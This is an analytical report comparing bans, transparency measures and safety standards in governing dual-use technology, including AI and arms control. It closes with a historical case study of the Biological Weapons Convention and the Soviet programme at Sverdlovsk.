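# Bans versus transparency and shared safety standards in the international governance of dual-use technology

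## Bans, transparency measures and shared safety standards: what each asks of states

States have made agreements to control dangerous technologies since the nineteenth century. Some ban an activity, others allow it but have states inform each other about it, and others set out how to do it safely. Choosing among these approaches is hardest for dual-use technology, meaning technology, material or knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends, because a state that gives up the whole technology also gives up its benefits.

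Export law defines the term a little more narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of EU rules, applies it to items, including software, with both civil and military uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but Germany also released it as a poison gas in 1915. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page, gives the example of a natural virus strain such as Ebola, which vaccine researchers need and a weapons programme could also grow. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. In AI, the software that steers a driverless car is closely related to software in guided weapons, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that a "smart" missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one.

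### Prohibition regimes

A prohibition regime is a binding agreement that forbids developing, holding or using something, together with any checks and penalties attached to it. Bans are one part of arms control, and CNAS classifies arms control measures by the stage in a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation agreements are meant to prevent access to the underlying technology. Bans leave the technology accessible but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties allow production but cap the quantity, and a final group restricts use in war.

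Complete bans have a better record than partial ones. States have mostly kept to the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, while the early twentieth-century rules on submarines and bombing, which allowed some targets and forbade others, broke down once war began. But when a technology is dual-use, even a complete ban on the weapon leaves a civilian industry in place, and the parties have to distinguish civilian work from weapons work. They can do this in ways that range from sending foreign inspectors into factories to relying on what a rival's satellites can see.

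The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on treaty breaches. It defines a material breach as repudiating a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one state materially breaches a two-state treaty, the other may suspend or end it. In a treaty among more states, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Individual treaties can add their own penalties.

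This remedy is awkward for a weapons ban because it frees law-abiding states to build the weapons they wanted to eliminate. But it is close to what CNAS regards as the real reason states show restraint in wartime, which is fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. Nazi Germany killed with poison gas on a vast scale but never used it against powers that could retaliate with gas, and the Syrian government gassed its own people, who could not retaliate.

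### Transparency and confidence-building measures

A transparency measure is an arrangement by which states share information about their activities with each other, without necessarily limiting those activities. Diplomats call it a confidence-building measure (CBM) when it aims to reduce misunderstanding and suspicion. Puscas gives the fullest recent account in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963, but the term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information voluntarily on major military activities. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made such measures verifiable through on-site inspections, and the Vienna Document of 1990 kept the inspections and added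 a yearly exchange of military information.

Puscas divides CBMs into actions to take and actions to avoid. Most are actions to take, such as publishing a national policy, announcing a rocket launch, inviting observers, or naming an official other governments can call. The second group, called constraint measures, is smaller, and states have agreed to these measures more readily bilaterally or regionally than globally. For example, the 1999 Vienna Document limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold within three years.

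A transparency measure usually asks states only to tell others certain things at certain times, and its value depends on its precision. In 2013, a UN group of experts on outer space proposed a simple test. A measure should specify who will carry it out, what they will do, why it is useful, when it is due and how to do it. It should also answer the same five questions about confirming that it was done. A pledge to "be open about laboratories" is too vague to pass this test. Filing a set form each year on every high-security laboratory does better, though somebody still has to compare the form with other evidence.

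Breaking a voluntary promise has no legal consequence, but it can have a political one. According to Puscas, states have reacted sternly when others abruptly dropped a long-standing reporting practice, which creates an expectation that states will comply even with measures they are not legally bound to follow. Quiet neglect may not draw the same reaction. Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention has been sparse and inconsistent, and a report that contradicts public information about a country's laboratories may make its neighbours more suspicious.

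Governments already disagree about whether CBMs lead towards a ban or take its place. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda described them as a possible baseline for legally binding measures. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan argued that CBMs complement binding rules and cannot replace them. Türkiye favoured a step-by-step approach that gave CBMs priority. The United Kingdom held that a treaty could not adequately meet the need for risk reduction, and that states would need CBMs to put any treaty into practice. Puscas observes that states' statements about CBMs matched their positions on the treaty itself, so an argument about the order of steps may really be about whether to have the ban.

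### Shared safety standards

A shared safety standard is a written requirement for how to carry out an activity safely, accepted by several states or their firms. A safety benchmark is a common test with a scoring method that measures how safe or dangerous a system is. Participants can continue the activity but promise to take care. For example, a reactor operator agrees to maintain back-up cooling, a DNA supplier agrees to screen its orders, and an AI company agrees to test a model before release.

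Other states may see certificates, test results or the findings of a peer review, in which operators or governments examine their peers' safety records. A bad result normally leads to recommendations and perhaps a follow-up visit. Harsher penalties, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, are possible only if a national regulator has written the standard into domestic law. Standards work best against accidents that everyone wants to avoid. They offer little protection against a government that wants to use the technology for harm, because a weapons laboratory can have an excellent safety record.

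Many standards start with engineers and firms rather than diplomats. Puscas reports that when governments began to discuss CBMs for cyberspace, many of the technicians who handle cyber incidents thought the diplomats were rebranding existing standards. Official talks on outer space stalled, and commercial operators worked out best practices among themselves to protect their investments. For AI, Puscas suggests that states convene experts to agree on common definitions and safety standards, and that they publish their best practices for testing. Disclosure and standards depend on each other here, since governments learn little from each other's test results if they used different tests.

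### How the families mix

Agreements usually combine more than one of these three approaches. Examples from CNAS's survey show that the kind of promise states make does not determine how their compliance is checked.

| Agreement | How other states can check or complain |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention; Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections |
| Bans on land mines and cluster munitions | States' own reports on eliminating their stockpiles |
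| Biological Weapons Convention; Seabed Treaty | Recourse to the UN Security Council |
| SALT I and II; Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | National technical means: each side's own satellites and other intelligence tools |
| Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925 | No formal verification |

One reason for the spread is that an inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat may also expose military secrets.

Transparency can also be a legal duty. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to let others visit their installations on the moon. Treaties that set numerical limits usually require data exchanges too, because a limit means little if neither side knows the other's total. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces, required the two governments to exchange figures twice a year.

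Arms limits, non-proliferation and export controls are closely related to bans. An arms limit bans weapons above an agreed number. Non-proliferation bans the spread of a weapon, and it can let those who already have the weapon keep it. Export controls are national licensing laws that support such bans, and governments often coordinate them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) dates the European Union's first export control legislation to 1994. According to EUR-Lex's summary, the current rules require a licence for every item on a common list, and also for unlisted items if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

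### Legal form, consensus and withdrawal

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty binds its parties and creates no obligations for anyone else without their consent. Signing is usually only the first step. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that a state that signs subject to ratification has not yet agreed to be bound, though it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification binds it. The time between signing and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

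Declarations, codes and voluntary standards, often called soft law, are not legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, has been drafting a definition of non-legally binding international agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented the latest version, which defines one as a written agreement among states or international organisations that does not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law. The drafters used the word "participants" instead of "parties". Such texts can still have legal relevance, for instance as evidence of how states interpret a treaty.

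CNAS judges that it matters very little whether an agreement is legally binding. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second, yet they have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. These examples show that legal status alone does not guarantee compliance, but they are weaker evidence that it makes no difference. An informal understanding gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a factory, and a legislature might not pay for an inspectorate that no treaty requires.

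Informal measures have the advantage of speed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes treaty negotiation and ratification as painstaking, and predicts that non-binding declarations will come first for AI. The likely result is a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions with none in charge. The paper concedes that a patchwork leaves gaps and lets a dissatisfied government seek a more favourable forum.

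The way conferences make decisions also causes delay. The Vienna Convention's default is a two-thirds vote, but UN disarmament negotiations have traditionally sought consensus whatever their formal rules, according to Prizeman (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office. InforMEA, a portal on environmental treaties, defines consensus as adoption without a vote when nobody formally objects. In an example from the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, there is no consensus if 192 states agree on a text and one asks for a vote.

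In November 2026, opposition from major powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The parties agreed to spend two years working to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

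Supporters of a treaty can get round a veto by taking the text to a body that decides by majority vote. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts that when Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. The vote could not bind the objectors, so a majority that takes this route can have its treaty sooner, but perhaps without the states whose conduct prompted it.

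States can also leave arms control treaties, which generally contain a withdrawal clause. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to carry out its obligations under the treaty.

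### Criteria of success

Comparing agreements this different requires asking the same questions about each. The first is which states joined, which matters more than how many did. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by CNAS, doubts that a ban can count as successful when most of the world has ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon have not.

Measures can also be judged by whether they change behaviour. CNAS counts arms control as successful only when it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use, but it accepts partial success because almost every agreement has been violated. By a similar test, a transparency measure succeeds if states hand over accurate information and rivals act more calmly because of it, and a safety standard succeeds if operators change their equipment or habits. In all these cases, it is difficult to show that the measure caused the change.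 Many of the successful bans cover weapons that were never very effective, and some governments may have given up nothing they wanted.

Two further questions are whether anyone detected cheating and what happened next. An absence of recorded violations can mean that everyone complied or that nobody was able to detect cheating. Detection is not worth much without a response. An international body or a single rival may respond, or nobody may. The last question is whether the arrangement survived a political crisis, because states most need these agreements when relations are at their worst.

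The evidence comes from nine cases. The first four are the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, military transparency between Washington and Moscow from 1972 to 2026, and nuclear power safety after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The fifth, on biotechnology, covers the screening of gene-synthesis orders and a proposed ban on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The other four concern AI: autonomous weapons, proposals to ban or cap the most advanced systems, shared testing and safety benchmarks, and the crisis lines between the United States and China.

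## Why dual-use technology is hard to ban and hard to open to inspection

Rivals who agreed to limit their weapons could often keep the same balance of power for less money, yet states mostly arm without agreed limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who can confirm compliance also learn things that would help their own side in a war. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

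### The transparency-security trade-off

In this theory, monitoring must meet two requirements before rivals will make an agreement. The transparency requirement is that monitoring catches cheating often enough that it is not worth trying. The security requirement is that monitoring does not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. For example, that state might bomb a site that its inspectors had visited. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the rivals will not make an agreement, even when both would be better off with one.

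Coe and Vaynman's model makes the transparency requirement exact. One state promises not to arm, the other rewards it with better terms in their dispute, and the reward stops if the second state discovers cheating. When the two states rely on their own intelligence, an agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is what the attempt costs. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. S is the most the cheating state can lose, which is the extra value that the agreement creates compared with its collapse. It loses S if the arming succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the arming fails and the other state detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. δ,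 which is less than one, discounts results that arrive a period later.

When satellites, spies and news reports make τ high enough on their own, states can make a "closed" deal, under which neither side admits inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the monitored state raises τ by accepting inspectors, permitting overflights or handing over data. Only open deals raise the security problem. If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, rivals could always reach an open deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because under perfect monitoring a state that cheated would do no better than if it had armed without an agreement.

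The model implies that a total ban needs closer monitoring than a high limit. A few hidden nuclear weapons would add little to a permitted arsenal of a hundred but could transform the position of a state allowed none. Dual-use technology makes monitoring harder by lowering τ, since permitted work can conceal forbidden work. It may also cause false alarms, which the basic model leaves out. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate makes agreements harder to sustain because honest states also risk punishment.

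### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a state gains 40 by cheating and loses 100 if other states catch it. Cheating brings no expected net gain once the chance of detection reaches 0.4, since 0.4 × 100 = 40. The agreement is worth 12 to the state that must admit inspectors, and each level of inspection harms that state by exposing some of its secrets.

| Inspection | Chance of detection | Cost in exposed secrets | Expected gain from cheating | Value of agreement minus cost |
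|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.1 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Heavy | 0.6 | 20 | −20 | −8 |

Light and medium inspection expose few enough secrets for the inspected state to accept, but a state still gains by cheating. Heavy inspection deters cheating but exposes secrets that the inspected state values more than the agreement. No level satisfies both sides. If engineers developed a sensor that raised the detection rate of medium inspection to 0.45 without exposing more secrets, a cheating state would lose 5 on average and the inspected state would still have a net gain of 4, so agreement would become possible.

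Negotiators could also reach a workable agreement by accepting a looser limit. If that cut the gain from cheating to 25, ordinary medium inspection would meet the required detection rate of 0.25, provided the looser limit was still worth more than 8. The penalty matters as much as the detection rate. If other states punished only half the violations they caught, the expected penalty would drop to 50, and the detection rate required under the original limit would double to 0.8, which none of these inspections reaches.

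### Historical evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. One covers Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction was at sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of a security agency that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

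Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build and which spies could see under construction. They did not agree on limits for armies or air forces, partly because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and only inspectors could have tracked such changes. Britain's Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. During the Cold War, most Soviet-American agreements covered weapons that each side could observe from outside.

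The documents show that officials worried about the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that it decided the outcome, because governments had other reasons to refuse a deal. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over their rivals, often all at once. A government that wants an advantage may reject a deal regardless of what inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. That is true, but the weaker side would have to sign an agreement that kept it weaker.

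### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every modern weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is "dual-use" doesn't help much in predicting how hard it will be to control. Political scientists who extended the trade-off theory used two variables instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical form, whether its military and civilian versions share a production process, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. A treaty needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low.

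Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It rises as the technology becomes cheaper and has more uses. Greater integration makes monitoring more harmful to the inspected country, because inspectors may also learn about other weapons that rely on the technology, equipment kept nearby, the country's capacity for wartime production and firms' trade secrets.

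| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements that rely on outside observation or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities: nuclear material, chemical weapons | A "dead zone" where agreements fail: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

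The researchers classified 24 armament technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. Three rounds of Soviet-American talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces, so states have been able to tolerate them.

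The classification involves judgement. For example, the civilian chemical industry is enormous, so chemical technology counts as specialised only because its military role is narrow. The intermediate predictions are also loose. Of the six cases that were hard to distinguish but specialised, three produced agreements and three did not, and the theory is consistent with either result.

The two versions of the theory also differ on why Washington and Moscow failed to agree a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The explanation in the later research is that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, because the two sides had moved them into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened at about the same time and made cheating easier to detect.

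The same researchers expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and inspecting their code could expose secrets about the many weapons and products that contain it. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what they possess, because use is easier to observe, but states could then respond only after the damage was done.

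### Ways to ease the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest three conditions that should make agreement easier. The first is a third party that inspects and reports only whether a state is complying, though both sides would have to trust it, and the American penetration of the UN inspectorate in Iraq is a reason for doubt. The second is better sensors, which can reduce the need for visiting inspectors. Proposed verification tools for AI chips and data centres are meant to do the same. The third is openness on both sides, because open societies have less to lose from inspection when their press and firms already publish so much.

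Negotiators can also choose a target that is easier to watch. Producing the nuclear material for a bomb takes a few large plants, while turning that material into a weapon could happen at many military bases, so a ban on production requires less intrusive inspections. A more drastic option is to ban the civilian technology as well. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, and then they would not have had to tell trucks from military transport. The economic cost would have been very high, and such a ban is realistic only for a technology that has little civilian value, or none yet.

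### Whether treaties change behaviour

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, the penalty for cheating is smaller than the treaties suggest.

Scholars have long disagreed about how much this matters. By the 1990s, scholars of the "managerial school", including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had found that states generally comply with treaties even though enforcement is rare. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They recommended technical help and better ways to settle disputes. They also recommended more transparency, arguing that a state has little to gain from cheating if it expects to be caught.

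Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the compliance figures but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that have lost three-quarters of theirs play no more wrong notes at concerts than others. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only mean that they promised little. The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

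In one model of a trade treaty, larger tariff cuts need heavier punishment for violations. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each violation brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get larger.

The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. The first strategic arms agreement of 1972 mostly froze launchers at existing levels, while states repeatedly violated the much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty, for example with Japanese and Italian cruisers 20% over their announced size. Coe and Vaynman regard such excesses as marginal, because spies would have noticed anything larger. But the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms at the end of the Cold War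 made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede this but doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, since the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. Their doubt is reasonable, but it leads them to discount the best evidence against their argument.

Oil tankers are a useful comparison because regulators tried two methods. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was a shared safety standard that made violations easier to see, but Downs and colleagues argue that it would not have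 worked without the power to detain ships.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the broadest statistical evidence, a 2022 review by Hoffman's team in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the study leader's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and only those on trade and finance succeeded consistently. Enforcement was the only design feature within negotiators' control that showed potential to improve treaties in other fields, such as the environment and human rights.

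The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defined enforcement broadly enough to include "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal penalties, so the finding does not mean that only sanctions work. The review also partly supports the managerial school, because the treaties that had an effect worked more through socialisation and shared norms than through long-term legal processes. However, an average over such different fields is a weak guide to a particular weapons treaty.

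### Hard and soft law

Governments can make an agreement strong in one respect and weak in another. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's 2000 scheme, which rates agreements by obligation (whether they bind), precision (how exactly they define duties) and delegation (whether a third party interprets and applies them). Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. A binding treaty is therefore partly soft if its duties are vague or if no outside body monitors them.

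Hard law makes states' promises more credible, because breaking it damages a state's reputation more than breaking soft law does, and because hard law often leads to domestic laws that citizens and courts can use. But it also requires states to give up more freedom, and its text is difficult to amend. Abbott and Snidal expect states to prefer soft law when there are many parties, when the facts are uncertain or when the subject is politically charged. All three conditions are common with new technology.

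Defenders of soft law add that it can be more ambitious because states do not have to worry about enforcement. But the argument of Downs and colleagues implies that when states can gain by cheating, they are most likely to break ambitious promises that carry no penalty.

### Stepping stone or substitute

Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law can be a "way station" to harder rules, but say that "often it is preferable on its own terms". Two rival hypotheses about transparency differ in a similar way.

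According to the stepping-stone hypothesis, transparency builds the trust and data that later limits need. Negotiators can use years of declarations to set a starting figure for a cap. Officials also learn from regular visits how much inspectors find out, which may be less than the officials feared. In the worked example, shared instruments and experience would raise the chance of detection and reduce the secrets exposed until a previously impossible agreement became possible.

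The substitute hypothesis holds that transparency lets states avoid limits. A government that wants to keep a weapon can publish some data about it, gain credit for openness and tell critics that it is dealing with the problem. Transparency may also weaken the demand for a ban by calming the fears behind it, which would make the agreement in the worked example worth less than 12. Shaffer and Pollack find that states sometimes deliberately promote soft law to undermine hard law. They expect hard and soft rules to reinforce each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree. Substitution is not always a loss, however, because transparency may be the most that rivals can get when no acceptable inspection could support a ban.

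The two hypotheses predict different histories. If transparency is a stepping stone, later limits should reuse earlier data and procedures, and states should come to accept checks they once refused. If it is a substitute, opponents of limits should be its strongest supporters, and talks on limits should stall once it is in place. The order of events alone is weak evidence, because a third factor may produce both transparency and limits. One candidate is the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest, which Vaynman argues can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones, which weakens the case for a more obvious candidate, better relations between rivals.

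## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors, and the declarations added to it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors and no permanent organisation, and one of its three sponsors, the Soviet Union, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Since 1987 the parties have tried to make up for the lack of inspectors by reporting to each other every year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. Their first attempt to add verification to the treaty failed in 2001, and their second reached its last scheduled week of talks in December 2026.

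Counting accessions gives the convention 189 parties, though some sources say 190. Comoros became the 188th party in February 2025 and Kiribati the 189th in May, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the negotiations. Eight states remained outside, and Guthrie's reports from the 2026 sessions mention no further accession.

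### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is a general purpose criterion, which bans items according to their intended purpose instead of listing forbidden microbes. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but an army breaks the treaty if it keeps the same microbe to put in bombs, or if it calls its work vaccine research but grows far more than the research needs. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

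As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the rule covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so the parties have not had to rewrite the ban as biology advanced. But it makes compliance hard to check, because inspectors who find a freezer full of samples learn little unless they know what the owner intends to do with them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare how much of a material enters a plant with how much leaves it, but this method works poorly for living organisms because they multiply and die.

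The governments that negotiated the treaty knew they could not verify it. President Richard Nixon had renounced the American biological arsenal in November 1969, before there was a treaty, and his officials thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. Britain proposed separating biological weapons from chemical weapons, where disputes over inspection were holding up a ban. Its early drafts would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the Soviet Union opposed this and the final text left it out. The parties avoided the trade-off between transparency and security by asking each other for almost no transparency. That was a reasonable risk if the weapons were of little use, but Moscow thought they were useful.

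Other articles oblige states to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, to refuse to help anyone else acquire the weapons, and to take the measures needed to enforce the ban at home. Under Article X, states also promise to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries regard this as what they are owed in return for giving up the weapons, and some delegations argue that sanctions and refusals of export licences violate it. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme. This dispute has come up in every later attempt to strengthen the convention.

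A four-person support unit inside the UN helps the parties run the treaty. The convention's budget is small. In 2025 the unit estimated that 20 extra days of meetings a year would cost about $600,000, which CBW Events put at roughly 30% of the annual total.

### Complaints to the Security Council

A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or take its evidence to the UN Security Council under Article VI. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but each of the five permanent members can veto one. The accuser must also produce evidence of what happens inside closed laboratories, which may have come from spies it does not want to expose.

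In October 2022 Russia became the first state to use Article VI, alleging that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Ukraine and the United States denied it. On 2 November the UN Security Council voted on a Russian draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Few governments seem to have believed the charge, but they had no standing inspectorate to send to the laboratories. An innocent state accused of violations needs such an inspectorate as much as its accuser does. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons under a separate arrangement, but that arrangement does not cover suspected production.

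### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972, and it expanded the work after signing the convention. In 1973 and 1974 the leadership created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed drugs and vaccines while secretly working for the armed forces. At the programme's height, Biopreparat and the defence ministry's own laboratories employed tens of thousands of people. The programme was illegal mainly because of its purpose, and the civilian cover was convincing because many of the same buildings and scientists also did real medical work. Some veterans later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the two sides had no agreed way to show each other that they were complying.

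In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military microbiology facility in the city, and the US government raised the matter publicly in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. The Soviet government denied any violation. In 1988, Soviet doctors toured American cities to present the meat explanation, and several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

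After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that investigated the outbreak in the city in 1992 and 1993. The team published its results in the journal *Science* in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and asked families and survivors where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern, and the team concluded that the pathogen had escaped into the air from the facility.

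A leak alone does not prove an offensive programme, since defensive laboratories can have leaks too. The proof came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network's purpose. Early in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. In April he issued a decree forbidding work that violated it, and in May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

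A ban without inspection had therefore failed to restrain a major power for some 17 years, and for 13 years other governments could not settle a well-founded suspicion. The Soviet Union also faced few consequences for the violation. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private rather than in public, partly because they did not want to weaken a leader whose reforms they supported. Later Russian governments have retreated from Yeltsin's admissions, and the US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

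CBW Events defends the convention's overall record, arguing that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared and that the treaty deserves much of the credit. The first claim is right, but it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because states also had other reasons to avoid weapons that are unpredictable and could infect their own people.

### The yearly declarations

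At their second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information in order to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts designed the first forms for these confidence-building measures (CBMs) in 1987, and the third review conference expanded them in 1991. The forms now cover the following:

| Form | What the state reports | In use since |
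|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories | 1987 |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1987 |
| C | Scientific publications | 1987 |
| E | National laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | 1991 |

A state with nothing to report can tick a box on the cover page. In 2011 the parties dropped form D, which covered contacts between scientists. They had not changed the forms since, according to a United Nations briefing in August 2025. The support unit has offered an electronic version since 2018.

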